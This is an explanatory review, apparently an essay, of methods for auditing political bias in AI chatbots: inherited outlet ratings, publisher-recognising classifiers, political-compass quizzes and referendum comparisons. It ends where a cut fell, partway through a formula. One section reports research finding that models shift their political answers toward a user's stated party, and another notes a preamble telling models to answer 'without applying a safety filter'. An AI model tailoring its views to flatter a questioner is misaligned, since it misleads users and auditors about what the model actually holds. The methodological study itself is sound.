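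## Can an outlet's rating be applied to a text?

In a citation audit, a cited article inherits its outlet's rating, which can be wrong for the article even when it is right for the outlet.

Suppose an outlet is rated −1 because half its articles would score 0 (neutral) if rated individually and the other half would score −2 (left-leaning). A chatbot would score −1 whether it cited only the neutral articles or only the left-leaning ones. The rating is a correct average for the outlet, but using it to infer the slant of particular articles is a mistake that social scientists call the ecological fallacy.

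The Wall Street Journal's news reports and opinion pieces can attract different partisan audiences. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe et al., 2025) scored stories shared by a panel of American Twitter users in 2017 and 2018 by the estimated party of the people who shared them, from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican). The newspaper's average was −0.34, close to the average of −0.39 for all shares in the data. But the ten stories with the most Republican audiences were mostly conservative opinion pieces, while the ten with the most Democratic audiences were news reports that were good for Democrats or bad for Republicans. These scores show who shared a story, not how it was written, since even a scrupulous report on a Republican scandal would appeal to Democrats.

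The label a text inherits from its outlet is least informative when the outlet is near the centre. Green and colleagues point out that an outlet can reach an extreme score only if nearly all its stories attract the same side. A moderate score can come from stories that appeal to everyone or from a mix of stories that each appeal to one party. This matters for AI because most of the news citations in Yang's audit of AI search went to outlets classed as centre.

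Researchers who start with ratings of individual articles can still end up labeling texts by outlet. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses individually labeled news articles to estimate the politics of AI training data. It classifies an outlet as left-leaning if more of its articles lean left than right, ignoring neutral ones, and applies that label to all the outlet's documents in the training data. An outlet with 90 neutral articles, six left-leaning and four right-leaning would count as left-leaning. By this rule, left-leaning outlets supplied between 79.9% and 85.9% of the matched documents. The margins of error reflect only the sampling of documents, not possible errors in the outlet labels.

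Even a correct label for an article may not describe an answer that cites it. If a user asks whether a story on a partisan website is true, a good answer may link to the story and explain why it is false. An audit counts that link as if the answer had relied on the story. A chatbot that debunked ten false stories from right-wing sites, with a link to each, would seem to lean further right than one that ignored them.

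### When the errors cancel out

Outlet labels make large studies practical. Yang's audit included roughly 33,000 links to news, too many for a small team to read carefully, but they led to only 1,795 outlets. Anyone with the same list of ratings can also repeat the lookup and get the same result. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, call publisher ratings the most scalable and consistent approach for large studies, but acknowledge that they may miss differences between an outlet's articles. For some questions, the outlet is the right unit. A researcher who wants to know which news organisations get visitors from a chatbot doesn't need to know what the articles contain.

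Errors in individual labels may also average out. If a chatbot picked 100 articles at random from the outlet in the example, some would score 0 and some −2, and their average would usually fall between −1.2 and −0.8. The outlet's rating of −1 would then be a good estimate of their average slant.

This works only if the chatbot's selection within each outlet is unrelated to slant. Let *s* be an article's slant and *p* the chance that the chatbot cites it. Over many citations, the average slant of the cited articles approaches

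*s̄* + Cov(*p*, *s*) / *p̄*

where *s̄* and *p̄* are averages over all the outlet's articles, and the covariance, Cov(*p*, *s*), is positive if the chatbot is more likely to cite articles further to the right. An accurate outlet rating supplies *s̄*, so the other term is the error. For the chatbot that cites only the neutral half, this term is +1, and it stays at +1 however many articles the chatbot cites.

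There is reason to doubt that this condition holds. Ad Fontes Media attributes the lean of The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal largely to their opinion sections. A chatbot looking for facts would probably prefer news reports to columns, so labels inherited from the outlet would place its sources too far from the centre on both sides. These errors would cancel if the chatbot cited both sides equally. But the AI search tools in Yang's audit cited far more left-leaning sources than right-leaning ones, so their sources would appear further left on average than they are.

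Selection could also favour slanted articles if a search tool favours popular ones. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate 13,508 New York Times articles from 2019 to 2021 for how engaging and how polarising they were. The more engaging articles tended to be more polarising, even among articles on similar topics. The same model gave both ratings, so part of the connection could come from the model treating vivid language as a sign of both. Cheng and colleagues checked its ratings against those of human readers on about 1,000 articles.

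Journalists at the same outlet also differ in slant. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026), which follows journalists who change employers, scores individual articles and plots how journalists' average slant varies within each outlet. If a chatbot relies heavily on a few journalists at an outlet, the outlet's average may misrepresent their slant.

An auditor can test the condition by having people rate a random sample of the cited articles without seeing the outlets' names, then comparing their ratings with the outlets' ratings. A consistent gap would be an estimate of the error term.

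### Classifiers that recognise the publisher

Another way to avoid inherited labels is to rate the text itself with a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples. It may need thousands of labelled articles, and paying people to read them is expensive, so researchers often use outlet ratings instead. Every article from an outlet rated left becomes an example of left-wing writing, so the classifier is trained on inherited labels even though the audit no longer applies them directly.

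In the best-known test of the consequences, *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, with labels of left, centre or right from AllSides. They removed the names of authors and outlets from the text. They then trained two kinds of classifier, one of them based on BERT, an early language model, and tested both on 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. They ran the experiment both with and without other articles from those 12 outlets in the training data.

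| Method | Accuracy, outlets seen in training | Accuracy, new outlets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% |
| LSTM (an older design) | 66.2% | 32.3% |
| Always choosing the most common label | 41.7% | 41.7% |

Both versions used the same test articles, so the articles can't have been harder in one than in the other. With new outlets, both classifiers did worse than a rule that ignores the text.

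The most likely explanation is that the classifiers had learned to recognise each publisher's style and associate it with a label. In a separate test, BERT picked the correct outlet from the 73 for 80% of articles. Always picking the most common outlet would have been correct for 10%.

Baly and colleagues tried to prevent this by training on sets of three articles: a starting article *a*, an article *p* with the same label from a different outlet, and an article *n* with a different label from the same outlet. Training reduces the penalty

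max(*D*(*a*, *p*) − *D*(*a*, *n*) + *ε*, 0)

where *D* is the distance between two articles' embeddings and *ε* is a small margin. The penalty disappears only when *a* is closer to the article that shares its politics than to the one that shares its publisher. This raised BERT's accuracy on new outlets to 51.4%.

The best result, 72.0%, came from adding the profiles of the outlet's Twitter followers. The profiles alone achieved 62.7%, more than any version that used only the text. This makes sense if the "correct" answers are mostly outlet labels. Only 1,080 articles (3.11%) had a label that differed from their outlet's.

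Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, justify using labels inherited from outlets by noting that only 3.11% of articles are labeled differently from their outlet. This would be a strong reason if people had rated every article from scratch. But the methods that Baly and colleagues credit for the labels, such as blind surveys and editorial reviews, are the ones AllSides uses to rate whole outlets. Surveys that cover five outlets at a time can't have produced separate ratings for 34,737 articles. If articles normally received their outlet's label by default, the 3.11% shows how often somebody changed that label, and articles could differ from their outlets much more often.

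A 2019 competition offered more direct evidence against training on labels inherited from outlets. The organisers supplied 754,000 articles with outlet labels and 1,273 that people had labelled individually. According to Baly and colleagues, all the top systems for detecting extreme partisanship did best when they trained only on the smaller set.

### From news articles to AI text

Researchers have nevertheless used classifiers trained on Baly's articles to measure slant in AI output. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) uses one called PoliticalBiasBERT to judge news stories that language models wrote from headlines. Huang and colleagues use the same classifier on AI summaries of the news.

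The summary study uses outlet ratings twice. Huang and colleagues gathered articles about the same event from outlets that AllSides rates left, centre and right, and labelled each article with its outlet's rating. They had 13 language models summarise each group of articles, then used PoliticalBiasBERT to label every sentence of the summaries. They counted a large gap between the most and least common labels as unfair. PoliticalBiasBERT had been trained on Baly's articles, which average about 1,080 words according to Volf and Simko, but here it was judging single sentences.

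Another of the study's measures applies the classifier to the whole summary and treats its confidence as a share of the content. If the classifier is 60% confident that a summary leans left, the summary counts as 60% left. But uncertainty about a label is different from a mixture of views, and a summary that is clearly half left and half right could get the same numbers as a bland one that the classifier can't place. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models underrepresent centrist perspectives. They acknowledge that comparisons with human judgements would help show how the classifier's errors affect such results.

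Volf and Simko's tests suggest that the errors could be large. They ran existing classifiers on 12 collections of political text, two of which contain statements written by GPT-4. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and reflect both the share of texts with a given label that a classifier finds and how often it is right when it applies that label. Both classifiers were trained on Baly's articles.

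| Classifier | Baly's news articles | GPT-4 statements, about 11 words | GPT-4 statements, about 62 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoliticalBiasBERT | 57 | 22 | 38 |
| AllSides DeBERTa | 65 | 15 | 75 |

The score of 75 shows that these classifiers don't fail just because a text is AI-written. Length probably matters, but the collections also differ in other ways. For example, the longer statements are labelled only left or right, while the shorter ones also include a centre label. GPT-4 wrote each statement to fit a label, so the classifiers are tested against GPT-4's own idea of left and right. Neither collection resembles a chatbot's answers to political questions, so the results are better evidence that the classifiers perform unpredictably than that they always perform poorly.

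More varied training data helps only partly. Volf and Simko trained classifiers on nine of ten text collections at a time, then tested them on the tenth. Their tuned version of POLITICS, a language model specialised in political news, averaged 84.9 on the kinds of text it had trained on and 64.1 on the kind left out. A classifier's accuracy on news is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on chatbot answers, which need a separate test with labels from human readers.

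Labels also need a shared definition. In Baly's data, "centre" means a centrist political position, not an absence of bias. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) counts texts with no ideological bias as centre. A plain explanation of how to register to vote would be centre under the second definition but would have no suitable label under the first.

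The browser study labels each text by its framing and tone, so it can compare AI summaries with the original articles. It finds that the summaries reduce political bias. Labels inherited from the outlet couldn't have shown this, because a summary would have the same label as the original however much the rewriting changed it.

### Models that have read the ratings

Large language models can rate outlets or articles without special training, but the web text they learn from may include the published ratings. If a model has learned Media Bias/Fact Check's (MBFC's) ratings from that text, its agreement with MBFC is not independent evidence that either is right.

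In an early study, *LLMs Left, right, and center*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 sites that MBFC had rated. GPT-4 declined to rate about two thirds of them and was especially likely to skip those MBFC considered centrist. For the rest, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with MBFC's and were slightly further left on average (by 0.08 on a seven-step scale). GPT-4 was good at telling left from right but not at finer distinctions. Among sites that MBFC placed on the left or far left, the correlation was only 0.12.

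GPT-4 saw only an address, so its answers had to come from what it had learned in training. That could include the outlets' articles, other people's descriptions of them, or MBFC's own pages, and the correlation can't be used to tell which. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) ties the model even more closely to MBFC. Its prompts include MBFC's definitions of left and right for 16 policy areas and tell the model to treat its training data as evidence, an instruction it could follow fully by recalling MBFC's rating.

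The largest of these studies concerns credibility, not political lean. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1. The models, all now outdated, again received only web addresses and could mark a site as unknown. Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had compiled.

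On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. This is evidence against the models having simply memorised the expert ratings. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise descriptions of each site from their training data, much of which they probably share. If so, the nine models' ratings are not independent evidence, even when they agree. The models can also share mistakes. Five of the nine mistook the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials.

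Yang and Menczer tested nine models for political bias by subtracting the expert rating from the model's rating for 2,683 sites and comparing the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Seven models rated left-leaning sites more favourably by a statistically significant amount. The paper reports the significance of each gap but not its size. The gaps are also measured against the expert ratings, whose fairness to conservative sites is disputed.

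In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) compared model ratings with those of experts and of ordinary people from different political camps. They asked three models about the lean and credibility of 27 American and 20 German outlets, using two phrasings in English and German and repeating each prompt ten times, for 22,560 prompts in total. The expert ratings came only from MBFC. For the American outlets, the public ratings of lean came from AllSides' surveys and those of credibility from a YouGov poll about trust. The table shows the range of rank correlations across the three models for American outlets.

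| Compared with | Political lean | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| MBFC | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Democrats | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Independents | 0.74 to 0.76 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Republicans | 0.67 to 0.70 | −0.24 to −0.01 |

The models' rankings of outlets by lean broadly match those of every group, but the parties divide on trust. For German outlets, the correlations on lean were even higher, from 0.89 to 0.97 across MBFC and seven political camps, although MBFC's scale is American.

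Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may seem left-leaning because they agree with experts, not because they have left-wing views. The table offers some support, since the models' credibility ratings are much closer to MBFC's than to Democrats'. But models that had memorised MBFC's ratings would produce the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-OSS named MBFC or AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations, Meta's Llama did so in 0.04%, and Mixtral never did. Mixtral may still have relied on memorised ratings, because a model can use what it has learned without naming the source, and Mixtral's ratings match MBFC's about as well as the others' do. The researchers warn that they can't tell evaluation from recall.

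Having a model label each article from its text seems to avoid the problem, but the labels can be unstable. In an example from *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a GPT model called an article right-leaning when it had to give a brief explanation and centrist when it had to give a detailed one. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) tests models on 12,000 articles with AllSides labels, then compares the models' labels with the framing of the summaries they write.

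A model may also recognise the publisher, as BERT did for four in five articles even without the outlets' names. To test whether a publisher's reputation affects the label, a researcher could show a model the same article twice, once under a left-leaning outlet's name and once under a right-leaning outlet's name. If the label changes with the name, the model is partly rating the outlet. Even if the label stays the same, the model may have recognised the publisher from its style, so the test also needs articles by people who have never worked for any of the rated outlets.

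## What does a political-compass quiz measure in an AI model?

A quiz can score the opinions an AI model expresses without reference to any news outlet. The usual choice is the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong", and respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each. There is no neutral option, so a respondent with no view still has to agree or disagree. The test gives a score from −10 to +10 on each of two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

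Academic questionnaires normally come with published evidence that their items measure what they are meant to measure. The makers of the Political Compass don't even publish the scoring rule. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) therefore uses its own key, for which human annotators and three AI models decided which way each statement leans. Those three were also among the eight models tested, so they helped decide how their own answers were scored. All eight scored left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one.

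### From answers to coordinates

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a version of the rule from earlier research. Each possible answer to a statement has a weight, and the weights add up to two coordinates:

economic = (sum of economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social = (sum of social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the weights independently in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 random sets of answers to the test's website, recorded the coordinates it returned, and looked for weights that would reproduce them. On 50 sets held back for checking, the typical error was below 0.01 points.

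In the quiz, 18 statements affect only the economic axis, 43 affect only the social axis, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Because the economic axis has fewer statements, each has a larger effect on the score. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on a single statement moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47. A model that switched between extremes on three economic statements would typically move more than three points along a 20-point scale.

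The centre of the compass is the average score of someone who answers at random, and it need not match the median voter of any country. A model near the centre may hold moderate opinions or strong ones that cancel out, or it may not be responding to the statements at all. Debevc and colleagues found a clear case of non-response to the statements in Google's Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the eight models they tested. Its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. For the largest Gemma model, the figure was 71% on the economic axis and 70% on the social one.

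*Large Means Left* (2025) claims that larger models are more left-wing, based on their answers to Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a quiz that compares users' answers with the positions of political parties. Debevc and colleagues offer another explanation for the same pattern on the Political Compass: larger models are better at responding to what the statements mean, so their scores move away from the centre, where random answers would put them.

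How strongly a model words its answers also affects its score. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, the share of "strongly" answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. A model can therefore get a more centrist score by expressing mostly the same opinions more mildly.

A model's habit of agreeing or disagreeing can also skew its score because the social statements are unbalanced. According to Debevc and colleagues, a model that always picks "strongly disagree" scores 0 on the economic axis but +4.36 on the social one, well into authoritarian territory. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) imply the opposite in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, so at most one of the two studies can be right about the direction on the social axis. Törnberg and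 Schimmel classified the statements by hand and found 36 for which agreement is the right-wing answer and 20 for which it is the left-wing one, with an even greater imbalance on the social axis. By their count, a habit of agreeing pushes scores to the right, so the left-leaning scores of AI models would be, if anything, understated.

Refusals leave gaps in the sum, and researchers deal with them in different ways:

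- Törnberg and Schimmel excluded answers they couldn't read, which were 6.8% of the total in the first phase of their study. If a model mostly declines questions about abortion, its score then reflects everything except abortion.
- Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, discarded the whole test if an answer was missing, which left 2,693 of 2,880 planned tests.
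- Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used another questionnaire and filled the gaps with the midpoint of the scale. This makes a model that refuses look like a centrist, though Barmettler excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the questions.
- Debevc and colleagues made refusal impossible in their main test. They read off the probability that the model gives to each of the four answers and rescale these to add up to 100%. A model that would refuse 99 times out of 100 still gets a position, calculated from the remaining 1%.

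### How far the wording moves the score

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed early studies and found that most made the model choose one of the quiz's four options. Without that requirement, models gave substantively different answers. Their answers also changed with how the prompt enforced the choice, with small changes of wording, and when they could reply at length. The models in that study are long outdated, but later researchers have measured several of these effects separately.

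Kamal and colleagues gave four small open models the test with the ten prompt wordings from Röttger's study. Settings that control the randomness of the output made little difference. The prompt wording had a statistically significant effect on both axes for all four models, with F statistics from 3.9 to 29.1. An F statistic compares the variation between prompts with the variation within them, and would be around 1 if the wording had no effect. It doesn't show how many points the wording moved the scores.

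Kamal and colleagues also trained each model further on eight datasets, four with political text and four without, and then repeated the test. Economic scores shifted significantly in 11 of 16 cases after training on political text, and in 11 of 16 after training on neutral text. Social scores shifted significantly in 13 and 15 cases, respectively. The results on another quiz, 8 Values, were similar. Kamal and colleagues point out that people, by contrast, don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae.

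The comparison with people is imperfect because extra training can change how a model responds to any multiple-choice question. If training on neutral text changes the quiz score about as often as training on political text does, the score fails to show discriminant validity because it partly reflects something other than politics, even if it correctly records that the answers changed.

Debevc and colleagues report effect sizes, which the F statistics don't give. They sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer order and other features for each model and condition. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, a modest shift on a 20-point scale. Most of the larger models still came out left-libertarian on average.

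Some changes had larger effects. In chat, adding a preamble with an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction. When Qwen models reasoned in writing before answering, their economic scores were 1.91 points further left than in the multiple-choice version, although only 12 prompt set-ups per model matched exactly.

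Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the test's official English, Spanish and French versions and ran each four times. The table shows the economic scores.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

All five models score left of zero in all three languages, but their ranking changes with the language. Mistral Large is the least left-wing of the five in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. On both axes, four or five of the ten pairs of models change order between English and either of the other languages. Some of these reversals mean little, because the three OpenAI models are within 0.07 points of one another in English.

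A poor official translation could have caused the differences, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a translation program to make new Spanish and French versions. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few statements, 12 held up. The exception was Mistral Large's move to the left in Spanish, which shrank from 1.72 to 1.19 points. The researchers also reworded the English statements by translating them into German and back. This alone moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, more than most of the language effects in Debevc's study.

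Other quizzes may be less sensitive to language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber and colleagues, who used 239 statements from voting-advice quizzes in five European languages and found very few significant differences between languages. When Levy Yeyati's team switched to a second ideology quiz, differences between languages remained, but their size and sometimes their direction changed.

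### The case for the quizzes

Defenders of the quizzes can reply that nearly all this movement happens on the left side of the scale. *POW* (2025) reports that David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them indicated left-leaning preferences. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites the consistent direction of such results as a reason for using the Political Compass. One badly worded statement is unlikely to explain a lean that shows up in 14 of 15 tests. But most such tests ask people to agree or disagree with short general claims, so they could share the same weaknesses.

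*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical defence of these quizzes. The researchers gave seven models the Political Compass and two similar quizzes, SapplyValues and 8Values, with ten different introductions to the questions. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the model and how much from the introduction. On the five axes they report, the model accounted for 90.1% to 98.1% of the variation and the introduction for 0.4% to 1.7%.

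This is good evidence of reliability. A model that scores to the left of another with one introduction will usually do so with the others, which supports ranking the models. But the percentages are easy to overinterpret because they depend on which models are in the sample. If differences between models have a variance of 9 and the introductions add 0.16, the models account for 98% of the total. If the researcher instead uses similar models, with a variance of only 0.16, the models' share falls to 50%, even though the introductions shift each score as much as before.

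Sakhawat and colleagues also left the 62 statements unchanged, reasoning that a reworded standardised test would have to be validated again. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the shifts that Levy Yeyati and colleagues got by rewording or translating the statements, but a ranking from English quizzes may not hold in Spanish. The percentages also can't show where the centre is because, like a correlation, they stay the same when every score shifts by the same amount.

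The evidence for what the Political Compass measures is better for its economic axis than for its social axis. Across AI models, its economic scores correlate at 0.92 with those on 8Values and at 0.91 with those on SapplyValues, which shows convergent validity, at least for the order of the models. Its social scores correlate at 0.72 with the progressive-conservative axis of SapplyValues, but at only 0.03 with the authority axis. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the social axis tracks cultural progressivism more than attitudes to authority.

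Their own figures make this less certain. The social axis also correlates at 0.74 with the authority axis of 8Values. The two authority axes are supposed to measure the same thing, but they correlate with each other at −0.19. At least one of them can't be measuring authority in AI models, and the researchers may have based their conclusion on that one.

They also tested predictive validity by having 26 models label the political lean of 1,063 news articles. A model's position on the quizzes did not significantly predict its errors. But each article inherited its "correct" label from its outlet, and mistakes in those labels could have hidden a relationship.

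### A scale built on theory

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) question the theoretical validity of the Political Compass and replace it with a measure grounded in political science. According to Barmettler's summary, the Political Compass exaggerates models' lean compared with this measure. Models are near the centre after their initial training on text and move left during instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests.

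Löhr and colleagues describe how Faulborn's scoring works. For the left-wing statements, the researcher subtracts the share that the model rejects from the share that it accepts, and then does the same for the right-wing statements. The overall score is

(net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

and runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that accepts 60% of left-wing statements and 30% of right-wing ones has net agreements of 0.2 and −0.4, so it scores −0.3. A model that accepts 80% of everything has 0.6 on both sides and scores 0. The formula thus cancels out a habit of agreeing, even if the questionnaire has more statements from one side than the other.

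This scoring doesn't by itself make the lean small. Löhr and colleagues applied it to the Political Compass statements and got economic scores between −0.57 and −0.92, not far from the left end of the scale. They tested different models with different prompts, but the choice of statements probably matters too.

The choice of statements determines what a score of zero means. A model scores zero if it accepts left-wing and right-wing statements equally often, which is a sensible definition only if the two sets are equally extreme. If the left-wing statements were mild and the right-wing ones extreme, a moderate person would accept more of the left-wing statements and score as left-leaning. Political theory can help a researcher decide which statements belong on each side, but someone still has to judge how extreme each one is.

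### Adapting to the questioner

People answering surveys tend to adjust their answers to the interviewer. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether AI models do something similar. In April 2026 they gave six models two quizzes, the Political Compass and one from the Pew Research Center, along with the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed most. They kept the wording of the questions the same but put a sentence before some of them, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

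When the questioner gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the 500 survey questions. A one-sentence introduction as a progressive Democrat raised this to 85–93%, and one as a conservative Republican lowered it to 14–43%. On the Political Compass, the conservative introduction moved five of the six models to the right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed on the left.

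The average shift for a conservative was about eight times the shift for a progressive, on a scale that measures the distance between a model's answers and each party's. Part of this gap is probably a ceiling effect, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions can't move much further toward them. Törnberg and Schimmel also report that models that began further left moved further right (a correlation of 0.80), which they see as a sign of accommodation. This is weak evidence about the cause, because there were only six models and those furthest left had the most room to move right.

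Their larger claim is that the usual left lean is itself partly an adjustment to the questioner, because models given a questionnaire respond as if a researcher were asking. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions, they picked the answer most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time.

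Another possible explanation for this second result is that a model might assume the questioner wants whatever answer it would have given anyway, in which case the 75% just repeats its own lean. Another check in the study is more informative because it replaces the imagined researcher with somebody else. On the same 30 questions, describing the questioner as an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers to the right by only 0.035 and 0.032 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. A student made almost no difference. If the lean were mainly a response to academics, a retiree should have removed more of it. The study is strong evidence that a user's stated politics can reverse a quiz result, but much weaker evidence that the default lean comes from a guess about the questioner.

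Users can also reveal their politics through the terms they choose. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about contentious issues in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in their politically loaded terms. One version might say "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed models. Loaded terms in a quiz could have the same effect, so a model's answer may depend on how a statement is worded as well as on the issue it raises.

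Explicit role-play can move scores much further. In Debevc's study, one mid-sized Gemma model had an economic score of −2.73 by default, −7.42 when playing a Marxist and +6.94 when playing a supporter of laissez-faire. The range shows how much of the scale a short prompt can reach, but it reveals little about the model's default politics because role-play tests whether the model follows instructions.

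### From a questionnaire to referendums

Even a perfectly stable quiz score might not predict how a model would vote on a concrete proposal. Barmettler tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year. The study compared models' answers to Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find candidates who share their views, with the same models' votes on actual referendums from March 2021 to March 2026.

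| | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 67 policy questions | 48 proposals |
| Possible answers | Yes, rather yes, rather no, no | Yes, no |
| Reference | Answers of 184 members of parliament | Parties' voting recommendations |
| Models analysed | 66 | 8 |
| Mean correlation of agreement with party position (8 models) | −0.77 | +0.34 |

The last row covers six parties, ranked from left to right. A correlation of −1 would mean that a model agreed less with each party further to the right. On Smartvote, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. On the referendums, most agreed more with the Centre party and the centre-right FDP. The correlation was higher on the referendums than on Smartvote for all eight models, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest this test can produce with eight models.

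The positive average of 0.34 doesn't mean that the models voted with the right. A model that agrees most with parties in the middle can have a correlation near zero, and none of the eight referendum correlations was statistically significant. Agreement with individual parties is more informative. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referendums than on Smartvote, while agreement with the FDP was only 6 points lower. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums.

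The Smartvote result is less clearly left-wing than the correlation suggests. Barmettler also used the parliamentarians' answers to draw a political map and placed the models on it. The models sat to the left of the average member, but the parties nearest to them were the Green Liberals and the Centre. Ranking parties by agreement therefore makes the models' answers look left-wing, while measuring distance on the map makes the same answers look centre-left.

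A model's Smartvote position did not predict whether it would side with the left or the right on the referendums (a correlation of −0.25, p = 0.55). This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with eight models, a rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.74 in either direction to be statistically significant. The models also had very similar Smartvote scores, so there was little variation to predict from.

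The change of answer format could explain some of the difference between the two instruments. Barmettler argues that reducing four options to two would lower agreement overall but couldn't reverse the order of the parties. That may be true of converting existing answers, but here the models answered new questions in a new format. A model that would have chosen "rather yes" might choose "no" when the only options are "yes" and "no".

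Another explanation is caution about change. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates (91% and 94% for Grok, 78% and 88% for Mistral). Because left-wing parties recommend change more often, a model that rejects nearly everything will disagree with them most, whatever its politics. The other six models didn't significantly favour yes or no, so caution can't be the whole explanation.

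Models may also have memorised the results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in accuracy, but there were few later votes, only eight each for Llama and Command A. Barmettler also argues that memorisation couldn't explain the move to the centre, since a memorised result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But if centrist parties were on the winning side more often than the others, a model that repeated the results would look centrist.

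The main comparison used German and a brief official summary of each proposal. Adding background and both sides' arguments changed few votes, and the models gave the same answer at all three levels of detail on 81–96% of the proposals. Changing the language had a larger effect on some models. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of proposals, but Mistral did so on 50%. Mistral's yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. A ninth model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the brief German questions, so Barmettler left it out of the comparison. With the full official text, it refused 13%.

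The study is still a good reason not to use a quiz score to predict how a model will judge actual policies. A stronger test would use yes-or-no answers for both the quiz and the referendum questions, and include only referendums held after the models' training data end.

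## Does sharing a party's vocabulary show a slant?

A vocabulary score compares an AI system's wording with speeches in Congress to see which party it resembles more, so it needs neither outlet ratings nor a quiz. Social scientists developed the approach for news media, and Puglisi and Snyder (2015), in *The Balanced US Press*, count it among three broad ways to estimate media bias. The score can order texts from left to right reasonably well, but it is much worse at showing which texts are neutral, because a text can resemble one party's speeches for reasons that have nothing to do with politics.

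### Think tanks as a link to Congress

The first prominent version used citations instead of words. In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo (2005) counted how often members of Congress cited each of 200 think tanks and policy groups in speeches, and how often 20 news outlets cited each one in news stories. They left out citations that criticised a group or gave it a label such as "conservative". They measured legislators' positions with adjusted scores from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that grades members of Congress on their votes. The average Republican scored 16.1 and the average Democrat 84.3.

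In their model, the probability that a legislator with score *x* cites group *j* is

exp(*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*) / Σₖ exp(*a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*x*)

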